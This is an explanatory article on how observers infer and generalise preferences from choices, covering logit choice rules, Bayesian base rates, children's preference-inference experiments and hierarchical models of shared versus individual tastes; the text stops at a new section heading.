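# How to generalise one agent's observed preferences to similar agents

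## What a choice shows about the chooser

Preference inference means working out what an agent likes from what it chooses. Generalising a preference means using one agent's choices to predict what other, similar agents would choose. Economists do this when they estimate demand from purchases, and computer scientists do it when they build systems that recommend films to one customer because other customers enjoyed them. Small children do it with toys and food, and many of the controlled experiments were done with them. The same problem arises for machines that learn from human choices, and for people who want to predict one AI system's behaviour from another's. In each case, the observer must first work out what a choice reveals about the agent who made it.

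In a standard example from developmental psychology, a puppet squirrel looks into a box of toys, takes out five red discs and plays with them happily. Several explanations fit these five picks. The squirrel may like red discs. It may have grabbed toys at random and happened to get discs. The box may have held only discs, leaving it no choice. Squirrels in general may like red discs, in which case any squirrel would have done the same. Or discs may be better toys than the rest, in which case anyone, including the observer, would have picked them.

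A *preference* here is a stable disposition to choose one kind of thing over another. A single choice or a passing goal is not a preference. Hu, Lucas and colleagues (2015), in *Preschoolers' Understanding of Graded Preferences*, give the example of a colleague who picks up a stapler: an observer concludes that she has papers to staple, not that she likes staplers. If a colleague buys an orange soda every day from a machine that also sells other drinks, the observer has some evidence of what the colleague will buy tomorrow. The *scope* of a preference is the set of agents who hold it, which may be one individual, a kind of agent, or everyone. A *demonstrator* is an agent whose choices the observer sees. A *new agent* is one whose choices the observer has not seen and whose preference the observer wants to predict.

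### Two base rates

The term "base rate" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. The base rate of options is how common discs were among the toys the squirrel could have taken. The base rate of a preference is the share of squirrels who like discs. Neither rate determines the other. For example, a box can be full of discs even if no squirrel likes them.

The base rate of options determines how surprising the five picks would be from a squirrel with no preference at all. If half the toys are discs, such a squirrel takes a disc with probability 0.5 each time, and five in a row have probability 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32. If only 18% of the toys are discs, the figure is 0.18⁵, about 1 in 5,300. If all the toys are discs, the probability is 1, and the observer learns nothing about the squirrel's taste. (These powers treat the picks as independent, as if the squirrel put each disc back. If the discs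 stay out, five in a row become rarer still: about 1 in 43 from a box with 19 discs among 38 toys, and about 1 in 23,900 from a box with 7.)

The base rate of the preference determines what the observer should believe before the first pick. In *Preschoolers use minimal statistical information about social groups*, Vélez and Gweon found that 4- and 5-year-olds, like adults, use sparse statistics about a group to infer what a new individual likes.

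A toy calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose a squirrel either loves discs and takes one every time, or has no preference and picks at random. The last two columns give the probability that the squirrel loves discs after the observer has seen it take five.

| Discs in the box | Five discs from a blind chooser | If 1 squirrel in 100 loves discs | If 1 squirrel in 2 loves discs |
|---|---|---|---|
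| 18% | about 1 in 5,300 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 1 in 32 | 24% | 97% |
| 100% | certain | 1% | 50% |

In the middle row, the squirrel takes five discs from a half-and-half box. If disc-lovers are rare, it is still more likely to have chosen blindly and got lucky than to prefer discs, although most onlookers would be persuaded that it does. In the top row, the evidence is strong enough to outweigh an observer's initial scepticism. In the bottom row, the evidence does not change the observer's belief.

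### From choices to utilities

Real tastes come in degrees, so a division into disc-lovers and blind choosers is too crude. Economists describe the strength of a taste with a *utility*, a number for how much an agent values an option, and connect utilities to behaviour with a *choice rule*, a formula that gives the probability of each choice. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, borrowed the commonest such rule from econometrics and asked whether children's inferences follow it:

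P(i | u) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The left side is the probability that the agent chooses option i, given u, the list of its utilities for all the options. The utility of option i is uᵢ. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The sum Σⱼ runs over every option open to the agent, including i, so the probabilities add up to one.

When two options have equal utility, the rule gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If one option's utility is higher by 1, the agent chooses it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. The agent's choices therefore become more consistent as its preference gets stronger. Adding the same amount to every utility changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between utilities. An observer therefore learns only how the chosen option compares with the alternatives. For example, a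 squirrel that takes discs over flowers may dislike both, but dislike flowers more.

The exponential form can be derived from a model in which the agent always takes the option it values most, but its valuation includes features the observer cannot see. If the hidden part follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the observed choices follow exactly this rule. An agent's choices can therefore look partly random from outside even if the agent is not careless or confused. Psychologists call the formula the Luce–Shepard rule. Later computational work, such as *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, uses the term "Boltzmann-rational" for an agent that acts on a rule of this form.

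The choice rule runs from utilities to choices, and the observer has to go the other way. Bayes' rule does that:

p(u | c) = P(c | u) p(u) / ∫ P(c | u) p(u) du

Here c is the list of choices the observer has seen, for instance five discs. The *prior*, p(u), is how plausible each set of utilities was before the observer saw any choices. The *likelihood*, P(c | u), is the probability that an agent with utilities u would make exactly these choices. If the choices are independent given the utilities, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the choice rule assigns to each of them. The integral in the denominator adds up likelihood times prior over every possible set of utilities, and dividing by it makes the result a probability distribution. This distribution is the *posterior*, p(u | c), which is what the observer should now believe about the agent's utilities.

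*A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, an earlier paper by the same group (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues), applies these formulas to a box of 38 toys and counts every toy as a separate option. A common type of toy therefore appears many times in the sum, so the choice rule includes the base rate of each type. Suppose a squirrel's utility for a disc is 3 higher than for a flower. If half of the toys are discs, this squirrel is about 25 times as likely as an indifferent one to pick five discs in a row. With 7 discs and 31 flowers, it is about 1,700 times as likely. If all the toys are discs, the two squirrels are equally likely to pick five discs, and the posterior again equals the prior.

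The model also assumes that the utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its features, which lets an observer predict an agent's preferences among objects it has never met. For example, if an agent picks assorted things that are all red, it probably likes red. Lucas and colleagues list this as a prediction for future experiments with children. Finally, the model assumes that the utilities of features follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², the only number the modeller has to set. Economists call this model a mixed multinomial logit, and they have used it and its close relatives to study which cars, telephone services and refrigerators people buy.

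### What children make of the box

*Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010) reports an experiment with 72 preschoolers in two age groups (mean ages 44.1 and 53.9 months). Each child saw one of three boxes of toys. The first held only one type, say red discs, the second held half discs and half blue plastic flowers, and the third held 18% discs and 82% flowers. A puppet called Squirrel looked into the box and took five discs, whichever box it was. The experimenter then laid out a disc, a flower and a yellow cylinder that had not been in the box, and asked the child for the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time.

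Every child saw Squirrel pick the same toy five times, whatever the condition. A child who merely linked Squirrel with discs, or who counted how often Squirrel took one, would therefore have answered the same way in all three conditions. Instead, out of two trials, children chose the target toy 0.96 times on average in the 100% condition, 1.29 times in the 50% condition and 1.67 times in the 18% condition. Random pointing at three toys would give 0.67. Kushnir and colleagues conclude that neither the consistency of the picks, nor the time spent with the toys, nor positive attention to them was enough to make children infer a preference.

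A second experiment took the method to toddlers of about 20 months. It relied less on the children's memory and replaced the puppet with a live adult, so that her pleasure in the toys would be easier to see. *Five-Year-Old Children Integrate Jointly Across Probabilistic and Social Domains When Inferring Preferences* (Balakrishnan, 2012) gives the ratio of the two types of toy in the box as 7 to 31. The adult took five toys of either the scarce type or the common one, and played happily in both cases. According to the Association for Psychological Science's press release on the study, *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*, the toddlers concluded that she had a preference only when she had taken the scarce type. This inference is sensible because someone choosing blindly from a box with 82% of one type would draw five of that type in a row more than a third of the time.

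Sensitivity to such odds may begin earlier. In *Infants Use Statistical Sampling to Understand the Psychological World*, Wellman, Kushnir and colleagues (2016) measured how long 10-month-olds looked at events and found that they, too, attend to statistical information about what people do. But looking times are weak evidence for anything as specific as a preference, and in their abstract they describe an inference about underlying causes only as plausible.

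The 2014 model fit the preschoolers' choices with a mean squared error of .008, which on a scale of proportions means a typical miss of about nine percentage points, and the value of σ² made little difference. The one visible discrepancy concerns the box that held only discs. Under the model, Squirrel's picks from that box are uninformative, so children should choose the three toys equally often and score 0.67. They scored 0.96. The difference from chance was not statistically significant and may be noise, but Lucas and colleagues offer an explanation in case it is real. Squirrel could have walked away or done something else, so even with a box full of discs it was choosing between discs and some option that the observer could not see. Adding one such unseen option to every choice improved the model's fit; in the earlier paper, the correlation between predictions and data rose from .93 to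 .95. If this explanation is right, the children's leaning towards the disc should disappear when the experimenter makes it clear that Squirrel has to take a toy.

These correlations give the model only limited support, because the comparison covers three boxes and any theory in which scarcity strengthens the inference will order them correctly. Kushnir and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that children infer a preference when picks do not look random. The group averages cannot rule this out. Even if every child made a yes-or-no judgement, more children would say yes as discs became scarcer, and the average would rise just as it did. The model has done better against a rival theory of choice, Tversky's "elimination by aspects", in which a chooser discards options that lack some desired feature until one remains. Lucas and colleagues found that a straightforward version of this theory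 missed many of the basic results, and that an elaborated version still fitted worse than the logit. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* reports that Jern and colleagues have since validated the approach with adults in more complex settings.

### How strong a preference

To separate the yes-or-no account from the graded one, an experimenter needs two real preferences of different strength. Hu, Lucas and colleagues showed a puppet named Duckie choosing between toys A and C five times and taking A every time. Duckie also chose between B and C ten times and took B seven times. Duckie therefore took B more times than A, even though the preference for B was less consistent and so weaker. Duckie never chose between A and B.

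The 31 preschoolers, on average 4 years and 5 months old, had to say which of the two toys Duckie liked more, and 25 (81%) said A. When the experimenter then paired each toy with a fourth, D, which had played no part in Duckie's choices, children gave Duckie A in 77% of cases, B in 61%, and C in 39%. These answers look like a graded ranking, which the children had to infer from indirect comparisons.

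Children could still have reached the main result simply by assuming that whatever Duckie takes every time is the favourite. So Hu and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 35 preschoolers, in which Duckie didn't choose any toy every time. Duckie took A over C in five of six choices and B over C in seven of eleven. The effect was smaller but still present. Twenty-four children (69%) thought that Duckie liked A more than B. When choosing on Duckie's behalf, 71% preferred A to D, 51% preferred B to D and 37% preferred C to D. Individual children's answers are a little messier than the averages. Half of the eight possible patterns of answers about D are compatible with ranking A over B over C. In the second experiment, 26 of 35 children gave one of those patterns, well above chance, but in the first only 20 of 31 did, which could be luck.

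Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave open another explanation. In the second experiment, Duckie passed over C twelve times, B four times and A once, so a child who counted rejections and ignored proportions would have reached the same ranking. The results fit an explanation from animal learning theory less well. Some theorists have suggested that a stimulus loses value when it appears alongside a losing one, and B appeared alongside C more often than A did. But on that account D, which had never appeared with C, should have beaten A, and it lost by a wide margin.

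The strength of the evidence depends on the number of choices as well as their consistency. Someone who has picked the same dish 99 times out of 100 has given better evidence of a strong preference than someone who has picked it once out of once, although the second record is perfect. Bayes' rule accounts for this through the prior, which lets a few choices move the estimate only a short way from indifference. If each option's utility has a prior variance of 2, as in the earlier Lucas paper, the most probable gap in utility between the two options is about 1.0 after one choice out of one and about 3.9 after 99 out of 100. Hu and colleagues left to future work whether preschoolers share the intuition that the longer record is better evidence.

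### Constraints on the chooser

Everything so far depends on the observer knowing what else the chooser could have taken. The denominator of the choice rule is a sum over all the options, so an observer who gets the list of options wrong will get the preference wrong, however carefully he counts the picks. If he believes the box was half flowers when it was all discs, he will conclude that the squirrel prefers discs when he has no evidence that it does.

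Very young children already make some allowance for missing alternatives. Lucas and colleagues describe an experiment by Ma and Xu in which 16-month-olds watched an adult take a boring toy six times. Some infants saw only boring toys available, while others saw that exciting toys were also available and outnumbered the boring ones. Later the infants could offer the adult a boring toy or an exciting one. Those who had seen the adult pass up the exciting toys offered the boring one in 44% of cases, against 9% for those who had seen no alternative. The difference is large, although many infants in the first group still offered the toy that most people would find more fun.

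Constraints are easy to see in laboratory boxes, but outside the laboratory they often stay the same for years, and people stop noticing them. A family that always buys the only brand in the village shop may come to look like a family that loves that brand. *The Role of Alternatives in Children's Reasoning about Constrained Choices* reports a study of this problem with 133 children aged 5 to 12. Some children saw actors choose freely before they saw a constrained actor, while others saw only constrained actors. The constrained actors either had no second option or had one that was hard to reach. Children who had seen the freer actors paid more attention to the constraint and were more likely to avoid inferring a preference. The effect was stronger in older children and when the second option was hard to reach.

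When one option is hard to reach, the actor still has a choice, but that choice carries less information than it appears to. An observer could account for this by subtracting the effort of reaching the distant option from its utility. A person who takes the nearer of two toys may like it better or may dislike walking, and the observer has to judge how much each explains the choice. Children who have only ever seen people take the near toy have little reason to think about the walk.

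Choosers also give other signals, which can contradict their choices. In an undergraduate thesis, Balakrishnan had a puppet armadillo draw five toys from a jar, all of the scarce type or all of the common type, and exclaim "yay!" or "yuck!" after each. The 64 children, aged 3 to 5, were asked to give the armadillo a toy he liked. She concluded that they considered both the odds and the exclamations. The evidence is slight, since each of the four conditions had only 16 children, and the difference between happy and disgusted puppets was not significant when she pooled the conditions (p = .10). Her question is still a good one, because drawing five scarce toys in a row suggests a deliberate search, while "yuck!" suggests that the search was not for something to enjoy. Emotional displays can also mislead. Hu and colleagues mention a coworker who scowls as she buys her coffee, who may not dislike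 coffee but have had a bad morning.

### Whose preference it is

An observer who knows the contents of the box, and knows that the squirrel was free to choose, can rule out two of the accounts from the beginning of this section. Five discs are very unlikely to come by chance from a box with 18% discs, and the squirrel had alternatives. The other accounts remain possible. A squirrel with an unusual liking for discs, a squirrel with the ordinary taste of its kind, and a squirrel that recognises discs as good toys would all take five discs, and with the same probability if the utilities are the same. The observer therefore can't distinguish these accounts by watching the same squirrel make more picks, however many it makes.

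The version of the model that Lucas and colleagues used for these experiments treats the preferences of different agents as independent draws from a distribution centred on zero, so the observer's beliefs about other squirrels do not change, however many discs this one takes. That was a reasonable simplification for a task in which the child only had to please Squirrel. The earlier paper mentions a common variant in which individual preferences scatter around a population mean that the observer also has to estimate. In that variant, one squirrel's picks are evidence about what other squirrels prefer.

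Preschoolers who see a single demonstrator seem to reason more like the simplified model. In *When Choices Are Not Personal*, Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues found that children took one demonstrator's choices as a sign of only that person's preference. This may be prudent, but the contents of the box support neither this assumption nor its opposite. What to offer the next squirrel depends on how much squirrels differ from one another and on whether discs are good toys for anyone, and an observer can't learn either by counting the toys in the box.

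## Telling shared preferences from individual ones

An observer can watch a second squirrel to find out whether a liking for discs is peculiar to the first. If the second also takes discs, squirrels may share the preference. If it takes flowers, at least one of the two may have an individual preference. But agents sometimes choose against their usual preference, so a few matching or differing choices may be due to chance. The observer has to judge how many choices, by how many agents, are enough to tell.

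### One taste for everybody, or one each

In their 2014 paper, Lucas and colleagues compare two models of a population. In the first, everyone has the same preferences, given by a single list of utilities drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. In the second, which is the model already applied to Squirrel, each person has a separate list drawn independently from the same distribution. Both models use the choice rule described above.

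A child may think that everybody likes crackers, or that crackers are simply good and people recognise this. The shared model treats these two ideas as one because either way the child will expect a stranger to want crackers.

The separate model can reproduce anything that the shared model can, since two separate lists can be identical. Bayes' rule can still favour the shared model, because it compares models by the probability that each assigned to the data in advance, averaged over all the preferences that the model allows. The separate model allows for a parent who loves crackers and a child who loathes them, for the reverse, and for everything in between. Its probability is spread over all these combinations, so it assigns less to the ones in which parent and child agree. If the two do agree, the shared model gave their choices the higher probability. Statisticians call this effect the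 Bayesian Occam's razor, and it requires no added penalty for complexity because the averaging already includes one.

A toy calculation shows the razor at work and also shows when it stops protecting the simpler model. Suppose a parent and a child each choose repeatedly between a cracker and a piece of broccoli. The parent takes the cracker 70% of the time and the child 90%. To keep the sums short, replace the utilities with one number per person, the chance of taking the cracker, and let every value from 0 to 1 be equally plausible at first. If someone makes n choices and k of them are crackers, the average probability of that exact sequence is

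k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

For the shared model, the observer applies the formula once, to both people's pooled choices. For the separate model, the observer applies it to each person's choices and multiplies the results. If the parent and child each take one cracker, the shared model gives 2!·0!/3! = 1/3 and the separate model gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the odds are 4 to 3 in favour of a shared taste.

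| Choices seen from each | Parent's crackers | Child's crackers | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 to 1 for a shared taste |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | 1.4 to 1 for a shared taste |
| 30 | 21 | 27 | 1.5 to 1 for separate tastes |
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 79 to 1 for separate tastes |

In every row from the second down, the two people differ by 20 percentage points. After ten choices each, a shared preference of about 80% explains both records well enough, since someone who takes the cracker eight times in ten will often take it seven or nine times. After a hundred choices each, a shared preference would be unlikely to produce both 70 and 90, and the shared model's simplicity is too small an advantage to make up for the poor fit. An observer who first believes that everyone is alike and later gives up that belief may therefore have reasoned correctly both times.

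### Broccoli and crackers

Lucas and colleagues used the two models to explain a well-known experiment on early social understanding. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested 81 children aged 14 months and 78 aged 18 months. Each child had 45 seconds to try a bowl of Goldfish crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli, and 93% preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both foods herself. In the matched condition she showed delight at the crackers and disgust at the broccoli. In the mismatched condition she did the opposite. She then held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" She didn't point to or look at either bowl, so the child had to work out what she wanted from her earlier reactions.

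When the adult liked crackers, as the children did, the two age groups did about equally well. Crackers made up 72% of the 14-month-olds' offers and 76% of the 18-month-olds'. When she preferred broccoli, 69% of the older children's offers were broccoli, but only 12.5% of the younger children's were. The younger children seem to have given her what they would have wanted themselves.

The 12.5% is one child out of eight, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about a half. Most of the 14-month-olds (68%) offered the experimenter nothing, and in the mismatched condition 81% offered nothing. Repacholi and Gopnik urge caution about this group. They suggest that many of the children who offered nothing did not want to share food with a stranger, and that some may have noticed that the adult's taste contradicted their own but not known what to do. If so, the children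 who offered food were not typical of the rest.

The older group wasn't uniform either. When Repacholi and Gopnik split the 18-month-olds at the median age of 18.27 months, the younger half gave the wrong food in 50% of mismatched cases and the older half in 8%. Only 26 children contributed to this comparison, so it is weak evidence for the exact age at which the change happens. Still, it is a reason not to assume that children in general can tell another person's preferences from their own at 18 months.

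The children's success can be explained in several ways. A toddler might offer broccoli to bring back the adult's happy face, although these toddlers found the disgusted face funnier. Repacholi and Gopnik also ask whether the result extends beyond food, since disgust is an unusually clear signal and children may understand taste in food early. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) argue that a child needs a truly subjective notion of desire only when two people have incompatible desires about the same state of affairs, as when one wants the cat to eat the cracker and the other wants it to eat the broccoli. By that standard, the broccoli task doesn't require such a notion, because it can be good that the adult eats broccoli and also good that the child eats crackers. A child who passes has tied a preference to one person, which is what prediction requires, but need not yet see desirability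 as something in people's minds.

### A simulated family

To model the change between 14 and 18 months, Lucas and colleagues simulated a child who observes her own choices of food and those of a parent and a sibling. Four foods are available at each choice. The simulated child sees ten times as many of her own choices as of anyone else's. The modellers picked the foods, their features and the family's preferences by hand, aiming to match what adults and children are known to like. Then the child meets an adult who chooses broccoli over crackers, and has to predict what this adult will choose next:

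P(broccoli) = P(shared | data) × P(broccoli | shared, data) + P(separate | data) × P(broccoli | separate, data)

Here "shared" and "separate" are the two models, and "data" is every choice the child has seen. The shared model treats all the choices as if one person had made them. The great majority are the child's own, so the prediction is crackers. Under the separate model, only the adult's own choice of broccoli is evidence about the adult, so the prediction leans towards broccoli. The prediction shifts from crackers to broccoli as the family's choices accumulate and small, consistent differences between its members make the shared model less credible.

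The simulation reproduces the shift, but if the two models start out equally probable, it also predicts an early phase that does not appear in Repacholi and Gopnik's results. The simulated child first leans towards broccoli, then moves to crackers, and later returns to broccoli. She starts out leaning towards broccoli because she has seen so few other choices that the adult's odd behaviour makes up a large part of her evidence, and it favours separate tastes. The predictions come closer to the children's answers if the shared model starts with a probability of 0.9. Lucas and colleagues suggest that children may be predisposed towards the simpler model, or that the early phase may exist and a study that follows the same children over time could find it.

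The only support for the value of 0.9 is that it improves the fit, and the fit is to two proportions, one of which is based on eight children. The simulation also doesn't predict an age, because its horizontal axis is the number of choices seen, and nobody has counted how many a toddler sees in a month. It does show that rational learning from ordinary family life could produce the change without a new mental faculty developing at 18 months. Experiments can test this idea.

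### Evidence for the shift, and against it

If children in the middle of the change give some weight to both models, stronger evidence of an individual taste should move them further. Lucas and colleagues find this in Ma and Xu's 2011 experiment with boring and exciting toys, where seeing the adult pass up an alternative raised 16-month-olds' offers of the boring toy from 9% to 44%.

The lower figure is more informative. An adult with no alternative reveals nothing about her taste, so a child who used only the separate model, with no view about what people generally like, should have offered the two toys about equally often. The infants offered the exciting toy nine times in ten, which suggests that they used their own taste to guess the adult's. The 44% suggests that they partly set their own taste aside once the adult's choices were informative. It doesn't show whether each infant was half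 convinced or about half of them were fully convinced.

The account also implies that evidence of disagreement should make the change happen earlier. In *Learning to reason about desires*, Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015) tried to produce this effect in the laboratory with infants aged 14 to 17 months. They first gave each infant a version of the broccoli task and kept only those who failed it. Twenty infants then watched two adults disagree about toys. One adult liked the dogs and disliked the trucks, and the other did the reverse. One of the adults also disagreed with the infant about food. Another 20 infants saw similar demonstrations in which everyone agreed.

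Seven of the 20 infants in each group gave the adult the food she liked when tested with a new pair of foods right after training. The next day, with another pair, 15 of the infants who had seen disagreement did so, compared with seven of those who had seen agreement. A further experiment tested whether the disagreement group had merely learned to hand over the opposite of what they wanted themselves. Twenty new infants had the disagreement training, but on the second day the adult liked the same food as the infant. Only seven infants gave her the other food.

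These results fit the account, but they are fragile. Doan and colleagues had not predicted that the effect would appear only on the second day. They suggest that the first test may have been one more example of disagreement, or that sleep consolidated the lesson. In the control experiment, 13 of 20 infants gave the correct food, which does not differ reliably from chance. The researchers acknowledge the low statistical power and report that a replication was under way.

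Their pre-tests are also useful because they repeat the mismatched broccoli task with many more infants who answered. Across the two experiments, 76 infants offered one of the foods, and 24 of them (32%) offered the one the adult liked. That is well below half, which supports the original finding about younger infants. It is also well above 12.5%, but these infants averaged nearly 16 months, somewhat older than Repacholi and Gopnik's younger group. A gradual rise between 14 and 18 months would fit both sets of figures.

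Parents report this understanding at a later age. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, a questionnaire for parents, asks whether a child understands that other people sometimes have different desires, with broccoli as the example. Based on four samples totalling about a thousand children, the estimated age at which half of children understand this is 28 to 29 months. Parents may notice the understanding only once a child can talk about it. Repacholi and Gopnik report that children's spontaneous speech shows an appreciation of differing desires at around 30 months, close to the estimate from parents' reports.

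Studies of looking time provide contrary evidence. In *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, Liu and Sun (2018) showed 13-month-olds in Shanghai an actor who repeatedly picked one of two unfamiliar objects and said she or he liked it. The objects then changed colour and position. Infants looked longer when the same actor picked the object of the other shape, as if this surprised them, but not when a new actor did. They also looked towards the expected object when the first actor asked which one she or he liked, but not when the new actor asked. Liu and Sun conclude that infants extend a preference to other objects of the same kind but not necessarily to other people. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) say the evidence on early understanding of helping and preference points to conflicting accounts.

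This is hard to explain if children start from a shared model, because an infant who thought everybody had the same taste should have expected the new actor to like what the first one liked. But the finding is only that infants weren't surprised by the new actor, and infants with no expectation at all wouldn't have been surprised either. Infants also had no settled liking for the unfamiliar objects, whereas almost all those in the broccoli task had just enjoyed the crackers. One way to reconcile the results is that infants readily project their own taste onto others but don't project one stranger's taste onto another, a difference that the shared model alone doesn't predict.

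### Between the extremes

Members of a kind usually resemble one another without being identical. Neither of the two models describes this case, but a *hierarchical model* does. It estimates each agent's preference together with the distribution of preferences in the population, so the observer learns about both the individual and the kind from the same choices.

In a simple version, each member of a kind prefers either A or B, and the observer can tell which once he has watched that member for a while. The unknown quantity is the share of members who prefer A. Let the observer's initial beliefs about this share follow a Beta(a, a) distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that is symmetrical about one half. When a is small, the curve is high near 0 and 1 and low in between: members are nearly unanimous, but the observer doesn't yet know in which direction. When a is large, the curve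 bunches around one half, and members are divided. If the first n agents all prefer A, the probability that the next one does too is

(a + n) / (2a + n)

The formula works as if the observer had already met *a* agents who prefer A and *a* agents who prefer B before counting the *n* real ones. With *a* = 0.1, these imaginary agents have little effect, and one real agent who prefers A raises the prediction from 0.50 to 1.1/1.2, or 0.92. With *a* = 10, the same agent raises it only to 11/21, or 0.52.

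The two models of Lucas and colleagues are the extremes of this range. As a approaches zero, one agent's preference is enough to infer everyone's. As a grows without limit, the share approaches one half and each agent's preference becomes an independent coin toss, so observing any number of agents doesn't help predict the next one's preference.

Usually the observer doesn't know how much the members of a kind differ. Suppose he considers a = 0.1 and a = 10 equally likely at first. His prediction is the average of the two formulas, each weighted by how probable its value of a has become.

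| Agents seen, all preferring A | Members alike (a = 0.1) | Members differ (a = 10) | Observer unsure which |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.91 |

The first agent's preference is no evidence of how much members vary, because both values of a gave it an even chance of preferring A. The second agent's preference is evidence. The probability that it agrees with the first is 0.92 if members are alike and 0.52 if they differ, so agreement shifts the odds towards "alike" by 1.75 to 1. The probability that it disagrees is 0.08 if members are alike and 0.48 if they differ, so disagreement shifts the odds towards "differ" by 5.7 to 1.

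Disagreement between agents is strong evidence that their preferences vary, because it is rare in a uniform population. Agents in a divided population often agree by chance, so agreement is only weak evidence of uniformity. Four agents in a row who all prefer A shift the odds towards uniformity by about 5.2 to 1, slightly less than a single disagreement between two agents shifts them towards variety.

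For preferences that come in degrees, the observer can use the population-mean variant from the earlier paper by Lucas and colleagues, in which the mean has a normal prior of its own. Let τ² be the variance of that prior, so that it measures how unsure the observer is about the kind's average taste, and let σ² now stand for the variance between agents. If the observer knows the utilities of n agents exactly, and their average is b, the best estimate of a new agent's utility is

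b × nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

When the variance between agents (σ²) equals the variance of the observer's uncertainty about their average liking (τ²), the observer should expect a new agent to have half the liking that a single demonstrator showed. The fraction rises to 0.8 if σ² is a quarter of τ² and falls to 0.2 if σ² is four times τ². One squirrel's strong liking for discs can therefore support anything from a firm expectation about the next squirrel to almost none, depending on the ratio of τ² to σ².

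### Learning how much a kind varies

An observer can learn how much the members of a kind tend to vary before meeting any of them. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) treat expectations about variability as something people can learn, so someone who knows that a kind varies little may generalise from one member.

Suppose the observer has met two members of each of five other kinds of animal, and assumes that preferences vary to about the same degree within every kind. The two members of each kind agreed, although different kinds preferred different things, such as discs or flowers. Each agreeing pair multiplies the odds for "alike" by 1.75, so five pairs bring them to about 16 to 1. If the observer then meets one member of a sixth kind and it prefers A, he should expect the next member to prefer A with probability 0.89, compared with 0.72 without the earlier experience. If two of the five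 pairs had disagreed, the probability would be 0.58.

In all three cases the observer has seen only one member of the new kind choose, and the choice was the same each time. He had learned earlier how much members of a kind tend to differ, but not which option this kind prefers. How much they differ determines how far he can generalise one member's preference to the rest of its kind.

The training study by Doan and colleagues can be read this way, although they describe it as a switch from one model to another. Most of their demonstrations of disagreement used toys, while the tests used food. On the second day, half of the infants saw a pair of foods from an earlier demonstration, and half saw a new pair. If the effect was real and held for the infants who saw new foods, those infants must have learned something more general than facts about particular toys or foods, perhaps that people's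 preferences differ. Training in which everyone agreed had no effect, as one would expect if infants already assumed agreement and further agreement was weak evidence in any case.

Such learning relies on the assumption that variation in one domain is a guide to variation in another, which will often be false. People differ far more in their taste in music than in their liking for clean water, so an observer who pools the two will generalise too little about water and too much about music. A more careful model would let variation differ between domains and estimate how closely the domains are related, but it would need more data.

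### Wrong priors and narrow samples

The effect of a wrong expectation about variation depends on the direction of the error. An observer who is certain that members are alike (a = 0.1), when in fact they differ (a = 10), predicts the second agent's preference with 92% confidence after seeing the first, but is right only 52% of the time. He discovers this large error quickly, because his confidence falls to 50% as soon as a second agent disagrees with the first.

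The opposite mistake takes longer to correct. An observer who is certain that members differ, when they are in fact nearly unanimous, needs to see 80 agents in a row prefer A before he predicts with 90% confidence that the next one will too. But with enough agents, the observed count outweighs either prior. After 100 agents, 80 of whom prefer A, the two observers put the probability that the next one prefers A at 80% and 75%, respectively.

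An observer who allows for both possibilities recovers faster, provided that he considers each reasonably likely at the start. If he starts 90% sure that members are alike, as the simulated child started 90% sure of the shared model, he is still 61% sure after the first disagreement. If he gives a possibility zero probability, no evidence can raise it. For example, someone who treats every agent's taste as independent will still put the probability that the next squirrel takes a disc at 0.50 after a thousand squirrels have taken discs.

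Collecting more data from an unrepresentative group will not make the sample representative. Suppose every agent the observer has seen lives in one household. Its members eat the same meals, shop in the same place and have learned some of their tastes from one another, so four members who prefer A do not provide four independent observations of the kind. If the household's members always share a preference, they count as one agent, and the prediction for an outsider should be 0.72, not the 0.91 in the table.

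The normal version of the model can include the household as a further level. Let ω² be the variance between the average tastes of different households, and σ² the variance between members of the same one. After n members of a single household with average utility b, the best estimate for someone from another household is

b × τ² / (τ² + ω² + σ²/n)

If the population-wide, household and individual parts of a preference have equal variance, an observer who watches one member of a household should expect someone outside it to have a third of the observed liking. Watching four members raises the fraction to 0.44. Watching more members can never raise it above one half, because they average out only the differences within the household. Watching four people from four different households would raise it to 0.67.

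A narrow sample also hides how much people vary. An observer who has met only one family, whose members agree about everything, will conclude that people in general agree, and will then generalise too confidently from the next stranger. Lucas and colleagues think that most young children are in roughly this position, because their tastes are broadly similar to their parents' and siblings'. The 14-month-old who hands a cracker to someone who prefers broccoli may be reasoning well from an unrepresentative sample.

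Lucas and colleagues predict that children who observe more disagreement will pass the broccoli task earlier. Repacholi and Gopnik found that children with siblings did no better than those without, but few of the children had siblings, so the comparison is weak. The household formula suggests comparing by siblings may also be the wrong test, since a brother who eats the same dinners adds little to what the parents have shown. A childminder with different tastes, or other children at a nursery, should teach a toddler more about how far people differ.

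## What observers assume before they have seen others choose

A toddler learns how much people's preferences differ by watching several people choose. Until then, he has to assume whether one person's preference extends to anyone else. In the Beta model of the last section, *a* represents this assumption. It is small if the observer expects members of a kind to agree and large if he expects them to differ. An observer can base this assumption on the type of action he is watching, on how the demonstrator performs it, or on his own taste.

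### Preferences and conventions

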